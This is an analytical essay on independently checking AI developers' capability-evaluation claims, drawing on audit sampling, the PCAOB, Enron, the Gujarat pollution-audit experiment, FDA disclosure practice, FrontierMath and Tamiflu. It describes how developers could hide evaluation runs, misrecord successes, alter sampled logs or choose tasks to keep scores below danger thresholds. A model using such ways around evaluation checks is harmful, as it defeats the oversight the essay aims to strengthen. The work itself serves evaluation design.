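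If one of the 36 turns out to be a success, projecting that error rate onto all 216 failures suggests about six misrecorded successes and a true score of 190. But at 95% confidence, the checker can't rule out as many as 25, which would make the score 209. That one error therefore leaves the claim unsupported until the checker has read more logs.

The checker should decide in advance what to do if the sample contains an error. A plan to read 56 logs and accept at most one error keeps the risk of wrongly clearing a score of 200 just under 5%. The risk rises to about 7.5% if the checker instead reads 36 logs and, after finding one error, reads 20 more and accepts the claim if those are clean. Adding to a sample until the result looks acceptable has the same flaw as repeating a test until it gives a low score.

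The 40 crashed runs should not be part of the random draw. They are an obvious source of error, and auditors examine items individually when they can't accept the risk of missing one. The checker would have the developer repeat all 40 under supervision, then sample the other 176 failures. The repeats determine how many logs the checker has to read:

| Successes when the 40 crashed runs are repeated | Further successes needed to reach 200 | Logs to read from the other 176 |
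|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 29 |
| 5 | 11 | 41 |
| 10 | 6 | 69 |
| 15 | 1 | 168 |

At 16 or more, the claim has already failed. At 15, the checker might as well read everything.

Checking only the failures can raise the score but never lower it. That is suitable for testing whether a reassuring claim is safe to rely on, but a fair estimate of the true score would also require checking a random sample of the 184 successes.

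### Why a fixed percentage is a poor guide

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared pool of AI evaluations in which an independent evaluator would repeat 2% of submissions. The evaluator would check every submitting organisation at least once per cycle and choose the rest mainly from systems that scored close to a safety cut-off. Focusing on borderline scores is sensible and resembles how the FDA chooses hospitals to inspect. But 2% covers every organisation only if they submit an average of at least 50 evaluations each.

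Each repeated submission is a whole evaluation, so it would reveal much more than a handful of logs. A checker who applied the same 2% to single runs would read eight of the 400, with only about a 28% chance of including any of the 16 misrecorded successes. Choosing all eight from the runs recorded as failures would raise this to about 47%. For a company with a million invoices, 2% would be 20,000, far more than an auditor normally needs. The strength of a check depends on the number of records checked and the size of error that would change the conclusion.

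The proposal also sets a loose test for agreement. The evaluator would flag a repeat only if its result fell outside the developer's reported confidence interval. For a score of 184 out of 400, a 95% interval runs from about 41% to 51%. A repeat with 202 successes (50.5%) would therefore raise no flag, even though it is over the danger line. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce the conflict of interest in self-evaluation but do not eliminate it, because the repeats cover only a sample.

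### Errors that a sample can't catch

All these calculations assume that the checker recognises every error they see. But a reader may mistake a correct but unusual solution for a failure. If readers notice only half of such cases, the chance of finding at least one in the 36 logs falls from 95% to about 76%. Reading more logs doesn't fully solve this. Readers who went through all 216 would find about eight of the 16 errors, correct the score to 192 and wrongly clear the model. The checker can measure how often readers miss these cases by mixing in a few logs with known successes and counting how many they spot.

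The calculations also fail if the developer chooses the sample, since it could pick 36 clean logs. Even a random sample loses much of its value if the developer learns which logs are in it and has time to alter them. The developer should first give the checker a code computed from the contents of all the logs, so that the checker can detect any later change. The checker should then draw the random numbers and collect the chosen logs on the same day.

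No sample of recorded runs can reveal a run that was never recorded. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who asks a company's customers to confirm the debts they owe according to its books. Their replies may expose invented debts, but not debts missing from the books, because the auditor asks only about recorded ones.

### Working backwards from the computing logs

To test completeness (that nothing has been left out), auditors start with a source that should include any missing items and check that each item in it appears in the accounts. To look for hidden debts, they examine payments made after the end of the year. If a company paid a supplier in January for goods delivered in December, the debt should appear in the December accounts. To look for unrecorded sales, they start from shipping documents.

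For an AI evaluation suite, that source is the computing logs, and the check has four steps:

1. Get a list of every job that ran during the test period, directly from the cloud provider or the system that assigns jobs to machines.
2. Keep the jobs that loaded the model or a late version of it.
3. Draw a random sample of those jobs.
4. Trace each one to a result file or to evidence that it had another purpose.

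A whole hidden run is fairly easy to find this way. Suppose each attempt at a task is a separate job, and 400 of the 1,000 jobs on the list belong to a run that the developer never reported. A random sample of six jobs has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the same 400 are spread among 50,000 jobs, the checker needs to sample about 370 for the same chance. Narrowing the list in the second step therefore saves a lot of work, but the checker has to do it, because a developer could remove the hidden run in the process.

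Missing attempts are harder to find when there are only a few. If the list contains 1,000 jobs and the developer deleted the results of 16 successful attempts, the checker needs to trace about 170 of the jobs. A computer could instead match all 1,000 job numbers with result files in seconds, leaving people to investigate only the jobs without a match.

### Checking every record by machine

Auditors already use software to examine whole sets of transactions. A program can compare a million invoices with orders and delivery notes and list every mismatch, which removes the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample. The PCAOB allows this, and its amended rules on it apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so most of the first audits under them will not finish until early 2027.

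The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that these tools change what auditors sample, but auditors still need to sample. If the program flags 2% of a million invoices, auditors have 20,000 mismatches to deal with. The IAASB's guidance on automated tools, *Addressing Exceptions & Performance Materiality When Using ATT* (2023), tells auditors to investigate these exceptions but allows them to test a sample if that gives a reasonable basis for a conclusion about all of them.

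Some audit regulators worried that auditors would use other parts of this guidance to justify ignoring a long list of exceptions and going back to ordinary sampling. IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) records their objection that auditors can't "unsee" what a tool has shown them. Similarly, a checker whose software flags 60 suspicious failures could not defend ignoring them and drawing a fresh random sample of 36 instead.

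Inspectors have also found more basic problems. According to the IAASB, auditors do not consistently check that the data going into a tool are reliable, that the tool works as designed, or that its output serves the purpose of the test. Failing to check the data is the most serious of these problems for sealed evidence, because a program can compare every invoice with its delivery note and find a perfect match even if the company invented both.

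American audit firms have also had trouble with a new rule about electronic information that a company receives from outsiders and passes on to its auditor. This kind of evidence misled Wirecard's auditor. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the firms, argued in its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025) that the rule was too unclear to implement successfully. The PCAOB has issued a policy statement on how to apply the rule.

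International rules on auditors' use of AI tools are not yet final. Participants in discussions summarised by the IAASB (2026) regarded human oversight of these tools as non-negotiable, and firms reported difficulty judging whether a tool was fit for purpose. The board published its first guide to managing the quality of such tools in November 2026, according to ISCA's *International News* (2026). Its proposed standards on audit evidence would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of the information they use, whether or not they use such tools. The proposals are open for comment until 15 December, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final versions for late 2027.

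Someone checking an AI suite should use software to confirm, for all 400 runs, that each result has a log, the model version is right and the times are consistent. Judging whether a recorded failure was really a success is harder to automate. Suppose an AI model reads all 216 failure logs, catches 90% of the misrecorded successes and wrongly flags 10% of the real failures. If there are 16 misrecorded successes, it will flag about 14, along with 20 real failures. People then read those 34 logs and correct the score from 184 to 198, so the claim appears to hold even though the true score is 200.

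The two remaining successes are among 182 logs that the software did not flag. The checker would have to read 141 of those logs for a 95% chance of finding at least one success. It would take less work to test the software on logs with known answers first, and to treat a corrected score of 198 as too close to the threshold to clear the model.

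## Choosing, paying and inspecting the checker

The sampling calculations assume that the checker wants to find errors. But companies usually choose their own auditors, pay them and decide whether to keep them, so an auditor who finds too much may lose the client. In the running example, an evaluator hoping for another contract could accept the developer's assurance that the 40 crashed tasks were too hard for the model anyway, without asking for a rerun. The evaluator would not have to lie and might not notice the bias.

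Concern for their reputation, however, gives auditors a reason to be strict. Investors would ignore an auditor known for approving anything, and companies would then have little reason to hire it. This incentive works only if outsiders can tell good audits from bad ones, which is hard when they can't see the evidence. Wirecard's investors learned how weak its audits had been only as the company collapsed.

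### Enron and the reforms of 2002

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large losses and debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing it and another $27 million for consulting and other work. The Congressional Research Service (2002) questioned whether so much consulting had compromised Andersen's independence. A serious dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen both fees.

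Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron. But the careers of the partners who ran the audit in Houston depended heavily on this one client. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

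Enron used a group of companies called the Raptors to offset investment losses in its accounts. The Raptors had little to pay with except Enron's own shares, so they didn't really pass the losses to anyone else. A U.S. Senate investigation reported in July 2002 that Enron's auditor, Andersen, had advocated the accounting method for the Raptors and later decided that it broke accounting rules. Correcting it cut Enron's reported shareholder equity by $1.2 billion. Board members, who could have overruled Enron's managers, told the investigators that nobody had informed them of Andersen's repeated concerns about the Raptors.

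No one can show that the consulting fees caused these failures, since the audit fee alone gave Andersen a good reason to keep Enron happy. Congress acted against both problems in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to public companies they audit. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years, although the firm can stay indefinitely. A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, now hires the auditor, sets the fee and hears the auditor's concerns.

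The company still pays, however, and it can still change auditors. Congress therefore also created the PCAOB to inspect the audit firms.

### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public company clients every year and most others at least once every three years. According to its *Basics of Inspections*, it picks most audits because they seem risky and the rest at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. Inspectors read the firm's working papers for parts of each audit and interview its staff. If they think something is missing, the firm can reply in writing before the PCAOB decides what to report.

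The most closely watched figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough suitable evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates, which the PCAOB published on 13 August 2026.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
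|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

An audit can be deficient even when the company's accounts are correct. In the running example, an evaluator who cleared the model after reading five logs would have done a deficient audit even if the model was below the threshold. PCAOB's *2026 inspections procedures* explains that inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts contain a material error, partly because what they can see is limited. The 8% figure is also not an estimate for all Big Four audits, because inspectors concentrate on risky audits, which probably raises the rate, and examine only parts of each one, which lowers it.

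### A sudden improvement

EY credits its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is sceptical. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's deficiency rate would have fallen only to between 14% and 17%. The post puts the odds of the actual drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. It also notes that the PCAOB published a study explaining a smaller improvement the year before, but none for this one. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but these are dated up to nine weeks apart, possibly because some firms persuaded the board to remove findings its staff had proposed.

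The post describes this as speculation, and the law keeps the relevant records secret. There is also some evidence against it. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) puts the Big Four's rate at only 12% in 2020, so a very low figure has a precedent. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved considerably, although laxer inspections could have helped every firm. The public can't tell whether audits improved or inspections became laxer, which is a problem for a body meant to make sealed evidence trustworthy.

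The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is politically vulnerable. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. The SEC has been able to remove board members at will since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's financial penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million.

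The new board has continued to cut back. According to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, reported in August that it also planned to close its investor advocate's office. But the PCAOB is not about to close, and Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, describes its plans to overhaul inspections so that they find poor audits faster. The SEC still has to approve the 2027 budget.

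### Changing who pays in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the client-pays conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

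The old system in Gujarat already had safeguards. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. In 2002, three former SEC chairmen urged Congress to set a similar limit for auditors of American companies, without success. The safeguards in Gujarat were not enough. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

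The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, so the plant could not look for a lenient one.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
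- **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

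Near the end, the researchers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. In the results for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, a suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just inside the legal limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Repeat readings in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

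Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for soot and dust, while the repeat checks found 59% over it. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. An auditor who had not taken a proper measurement could safely, and with little effort, report a reading just under the limit whether the plant was dirty or clean.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut the share of these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors joining the new scheme. In Gujarat, at least, the same people became much more honest when their incentives changed, although some psychologists doubt that auditors can be impartial about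 clients whose interests they share.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, about six months after the last audits. The drop was mainly in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules inflated the average effect, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

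### Four changes at once

Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The accuracy payments offer a rough clue because they began a year after the rest. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had fallen through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the payments began. But the researchers did not assign these payments at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

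Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts probably depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no repeat checks can still invent the readings. Repeat checks do less good if plants can keep hiring the most lenient auditor, and an assigned auditor whose fee is too small can't afford to do the work. Their argument is plausible, and it suggests that copying only the cheapest part would be risky.

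Some limits would remain even with all four. About 30% of the plants under the new rules submitted no audit report, so honest auditors did not solve the problem of missing reports. The experiment lasted only two years, and plants might eventually have learned to bribe the people doing the repeat checks.

Gujarat's regulator approved a revised audit scheme in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded part of the research. The scheme included random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that now assigns auditors across the state, so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who inspects a plant. Plants still pay for their audits, but they can't negotiate the fee.

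### Public reviewers, private fees

A drug sponsor can't choose its checker either. Only the FDA can approve a drug for sale in the United States, and its reviewers are public employees. But sponsors have paid the agency fees since 1992. The fee for a major new application is now more than $4 million, and fees as a whole cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. The application fee is the same whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and a rejected sponsor can't go to another American agency, which removes the most obvious form of the conflict of interest.

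Critics see a subtler problem with the fees. Congress has to renew them every five years, and the FDA negotiates with industry over what it will do in return, including meeting deadlines for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need new serious warnings. FDA staff disputed the data.

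Defenders point out that slow reviews also harm patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, also in 2008, estimated that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with at most about 56,000 lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. The estimate of years lost leaves out drugs that stayed on sale but did little good.

Neither study isolates the effect of who pays. The fees and the deadlines were introduced together, so an agency funded entirely by taxpayers might make the same mistakes under the same deadlines. The fees probably bias individual decisions less than an auditor's fee does, because no reviewer loses a client by rejecting an application. They may well have more influence on the agency's priorities. A public AI evaluator could charge developers in the same way, but it should not let them negotiate how long it may test a model.

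### Access as a form of payment

AI evaluators have an additional reason to please developers, who can limit their access to models. An auditor of a public company can insist on seeing the ledgers, because the law requires the company to get an audit opinion. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that when AI developers share confidential information with outside evaluators, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can influence when an evaluation happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Even an evaluator that takes no money may therefore get less access to the next model after a harsh report.

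Few people are qualified to check AI evaluations. To check a suite of AI engineering tasks, an evaluator needs to know how AI models fail, how to get their best performance and what real AI research involves. Many people learn this at the companies under test. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, came from OpenAI, and so did Miles Brundage. Excluding everyone with that background would leave very few experts, but a checker may go easy on former colleagues or a possible future employer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and their checkers, in either direction, along with public disclosure of financial ties.

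### Who owned the mathematics test

A dispute in January 2025 showed how a developer's money can complicate an outside test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with unpublished answers. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the problems.

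A contractor for Epoch complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for them. Epoch's associate director apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure (Fortune, 2025). According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had both the questions and the solutions for most of them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but could have told the contributors that an AI company was paying.

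OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that drew attention to the funding, argued for a written promise because breaking it would carry a greater legal risk. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Still, outsiders had thought that no developer had access to the answers, when OpenAI did and only its competitors did not.

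Epoch responded by preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions. It also promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The gap between this score and OpenAI's earlier figure is a reason to let evaluators run and publish their own tests, as Epoch's contract did. It does not show that OpenAI's figure was false, because that figure came from a different version of the model, with a different set-up and different problems.

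Hiding the answers protects only against inflated scores. A developer that wants a low score could commission problems that are too hard, so the evaluator also needs to control the tasks and the set-up.

### Ways to loosen the developer's hold

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The older fields suggest four changes, which developers and governments could combine:

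| Change | How it would work | What it would prevent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Large developers pay a compulsory levy, and a central body pays evaluators a fixed rate | A developer withholding payment after a bad report | Developers may lobby over the size of the levy |
| Assigned evaluators | The central body chooses from a list of qualified evaluators | Shopping for a lenient one | The list may be very short |
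| Public evaluators | Government staff run the test with a legal right of access | Dependence on the developer's goodwill | Political pressure and uncompetitive pay |
| Repeat checks | A second evaluator redoes some of the work | Careless or lenient evaluation | More people see the secret tasks |

The PCAOB is a large precedent for pooled fees. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory charge, and larger companies pay more. A much smaller levy could fund AI evaluations. If ten evaluations a year cost $3 million each, and a second team repeated two of them at the same price, the pool would need $36 million. The fixed rate has to cover thorough work, or the pool will fund cut-price checks like the audits in Gujarat.

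Random assignment is harder with few evaluators. If four are on the list and two have recent ties to the developer, the draw is between the other two. Changing evaluators for every model would also waste effort, because each new one has to learn the developer's software. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's books is costly, and longer assignments would make sense here too. The developer should not be able to end the assignment early.

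Repeat checks are also a weaker deterrent when each evaluator has few clients. If each audit has a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor with ten clients has an 89% chance of facing at least one repeat, but an evaluator with two clients has only a 36% chance. Suppose a lenient report would bring an evaluator $1 million in future work. Even if a repeat always exposed the leniency, a 20% chance of one would deter the evaluator only if it expected to lose more than $5 million when caught. Repeating every evaluation would be better for the few claims that a model is just below a danger threshold.

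Paying evaluators for accuracy is probably the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. The auditors and the engineering colleges measured the same chimneys with the same equipment, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence that one was wrong. If one AI evaluator gets a score of 46% and another gets 53%, the second may simply have built better tools. A bonus for agreeing with the other team could discourage both from trying anything new. The central body could instead pay a bonus to an evaluator that raises the score using a method the developer had missed, provided the evaluator documents the method and others can reproduce it.

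### Private or public evaluators

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, because governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the work alone. Private organisations can offer higher salaries and change their methods without waiting for new legislation. Several competing evaluators are also less likely to share a blind spot. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it does not make the proposal wrong.

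Government evaluators don't need to win clients, and a law can give them access that developers can't refuse. They can also handle material that would be dangerous in private hands, such as detailed biological attack scenarios. Yet governments buy AI systems and want their own country's companies to succeed, so they are not neutral either. A new administration can replace an agency's leaders or cut its budget, as happened recently at the PCAOB.

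A mixed system seems the most promising. Private evaluators would do most of the testing, while a public body would assign them, pay them from a levy and repeat the most important evaluations itself. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Their proposal does not by itself stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, and the Gujarat experiment gives good reason to add that restriction.

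The public body would need to avoid the suspicion that now surrounds the PCAOB's inspection results. It could keep every finding its staff proposed, record who changed or removed it and why, and publish the number of changes each year. Fixed terms for its leaders and a levy set several years ahead would make it harder for a government to punish the body for unwelcome findings.

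## Reporting a finding without publishing the evidence

Even an independent, well-paid checker has to tell the public what it found without revealing the tasks or the run logs. Auditors issue a short opinion in standard wording and publish very little of their reasoning, while drug regulators publish much more of theirs, with trade secrets blacked out.

### Four opinions

The auditor of an American public company gives one of four opinions. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* covers the clean (or "unqualified") opinion, and *AS 3105* covers the other three. The last column of the table gives an AI equivalent of each, with a developer's safety report in place of the accounts.

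| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | Equivalent for an AI safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The accounts are fair in every way that matters | The published results are right |
| Qualified | They are fair, except for a specific problem or something the auditor could not check | The results are right, except that the engineering score leaves out 40 crashed runs |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are not fair | The model is above several danger thresholds that the developer says it is below |
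| Disclaimer | The auditor can't form an opinion | The developer withheld the run logs, so the checker can't tell |

The PCAOB regulates the wording of audit opinions. A qualified opinion must contain the word "except" or "exception", because phrases such as "subject to" are not "clear or forceful enough". An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not vouch for individual figures. The auditor also may not list the work done, since the list could distract readers from the missing opinion. An AI checker should follow the same rules. If it wrote that it had no opinion on the danger threshold but had confirmed the arithmetic and interviewed 12 staff, the developer could quote only the part about the arithmetic and interviews.

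When a company significantly restricts what its auditor can examine, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. Brundage and colleagues cite this accounting standard as precedent for their proposal that AI auditors draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without a good reason. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because a disclaimer means only that the auditor doesn't know. Still, their rule seems better for claims about dangerous abilities, because under the accounting rule a developer with a bad result could withhold the logs and get a neutral disclaimer.

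### Reasonable and limited assurance

The strength of an opinion also depends on how much the auditor checked. The IAASB recognises two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion, such as "the accounts are fair". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. American public companies get an audit with reasonable assurance once a year and a limited review in the other quarters.

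A report that "nothing came to our attention" can be true but sound too reassuring. In the running example, a checker that read only eight random logs would probably miss all 16 misrecorded successes and could still truthfully say this. A limited-assurance report on an AI evaluation should therefore state how many logs the checker read and how likely it was to miss an error large enough to matter.

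### Explaining the hardest judgements

For most of the last century, clean opinions were nearly identical, so readers learned little beyond the fact that the company had passed. Since 2019, auditors of large American companies have also had to describe "critical audit matters", the parts of the audit that required especially difficult judgements about material items. A typical example is the value of an acquired business, which depends on forecasts of its profits. The auditor explains why the matter was difficult and how the audit dealt with it. The PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one critical audit matter.

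These paragraphs don't change the opinion, and the auditor may not use them to soften it or to replace a qualified opinion. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to reveal unpublished information about the company unless readers need it to understand why the matter was difficult or what the auditor did about it. An AI checker could use the same test, and could explain the dispute over the crashed runs in a paragraph without describing any of the tasks.

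### What readers think an opinion means

A clean opinion means that the accounts give a fair picture under the accounting rules, not that the company is well run, free of fraud or likely to survive. An auditor can give a clean opinion and add a paragraph warning of substantial doubt about whether the company can stay in business.

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an audit provides and what the public expects of it. In 2001, McEnroe and Martens compared the views of audit partners and investors. The investors expected more from auditors than the partners did on fraud, illegal acts, internal controls and disclosure, and wanted auditors to act as public watchdogs.

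These expectations don't match the record well. In a 2024 study of nearly 2,000 cases of workplace fraud, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that outside auditors had uncovered only 3% of them, while 43% were uncovered through tips. This comparison is somewhat unfair to auditors, because many of the frauds were too small to affect the accounts materially. Bankruptcies are a better test. A 2013 research review by Carson and colleagues found that for 40% to 50% of bankrupt American companies, the last audit report before bankruptcy contained no warning about the company's survival.

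Some standard wording probably contributes to the gap. American auditors write in their reports that they examined evidence "on a test basis", meaning that they looked at a sample. They also promise "reasonable assurance" without giving a percentage. Readers of an AI checker's opinion could easily take "below the danger threshold" to mean "safe", even if the checker had examined only one suite of engineering tasks. The opinion should therefore state in plain words what the checker did not test.

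### What drug regulators publish

When the FDA approves a new drug, it posts its medical and statistical reviews with the confidential parts blacked out. Outsiders can read the reasoning behind the decision, which is how they learned that the agency's reviewers disagreed about aducanumab.

The FDA was much more secretive about rejections. It explains a rejection to the company in a "complete response letter", and until 2025 it generally let the company decide what to tell the public. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* describes a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons for rejection given in the letters (14%).

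When the FDA considers an application too deficient to review, it sends the company a refuse-to-file letter. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that companies had made public only 16 of 103 such refusals and 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave for them (5%). AI developers would have a similar incentive to summarise a critical report selectively, so the checker should publish its own opinion.

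In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 rejection letters in a public database. All of them concerned drugs that the agency later approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The bigger change came in September, when the agency released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or had been withdrawn. Wicks and Butler (2025, *Radical Transparency, Act II*) describe this as the first public access to such letters. The FDA also promised to release new letters promptly.

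In April 2026 the FDA paused the promised releases after a law firm petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The petition demanded that the agency "immediately cease publishing" the letters (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). The FDA posted 14 more in July (Fierce Biotech, 2026). In October, in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026), it committed to being as forthcoming as possible. But by 12 November it appeared to have paused again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

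Eva Temkin, a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert*, argues that the FDA violates its own regulations by publishing letters about unapproved drugs. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wrote that he had dropped an earlier plan to publish the letters because redacting them would take too many staff. An AI checker could avoid both problems by agreeing on publication in its contract and budgeting for redaction before the test begins.

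Europe publishes more of the companies' own evidence. Since 2015, EMA's policy has been to publish the clinical reports that companies submit, which can run to thousands of pages per trial. A planned second phase, covering patient-level data, has never taken effect, so the data from EMA's recent pilot also stay unpublished (EMA, 2024). People in the EU can request unpublished documents, including lists of individual patients' results, but EMA refuses requests while it is still deciding on the drug and removes personal details before releasing anything.

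These reports contain far more than journal articles do. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a German analysis of 12 basic items, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and what side effects occurred. The full reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, compared with 46% for the journal articles.

### What the Tamiflu reports revealed

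Governments spent heavily on the flu drug Tamiflu in the 2000s, partly because they believed it prevented pneumonia and other complications. Much of that belief came from a 2003 analysis of ten trials by its manufacturer, Roche. Only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. The FDA knew of the same trials but concluded that they had not shown a reduction in complications, while the EMA and advisers to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded that they had.

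In 2009 researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, asked Roche for the data. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) describes how Roche offered access under a contract that would have kept both the data and the contract secret. The researchers refused to sign. In December Roche publicly promised the full reports "within the coming days" but supplied only about 3,200 pages of excerpts.

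The researchers did not realise at first that these were incomplete. They got tens of thousands more pages from EMA, which itself lacked full reports for at least 15 trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. An AI checker could make the same mistake, so it should get a full list of the developer's records before deciding which ones it needs.

Even the partial reports showed outsiders that serious side effects had occurred in trials whose published papers mentioned none. The reports also showed how Roche had decided whether to count a case of pneumonia as a complication of flu or as a side effect, a choice that could change whether the drug appeared to prevent complications.

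Roche released full reports in 2013. The Cochrane team concluded in 2014 that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours and lowered the risk of developing symptoms when taken preventively, but did not clearly reduce hospital admissions.

In 2015, a Roche-funded reanalysis of patient-level data found that among patients with confirmed flu, 0.6% of those on Tamiflu went into hospital, compared with 1.7% of those on placebo. The Cochrane team objected to counting only confirmed cases because some of the tests looked for antibodies, and if Tamiflu reduced antibody production, those tests could miss infections in people taking it.

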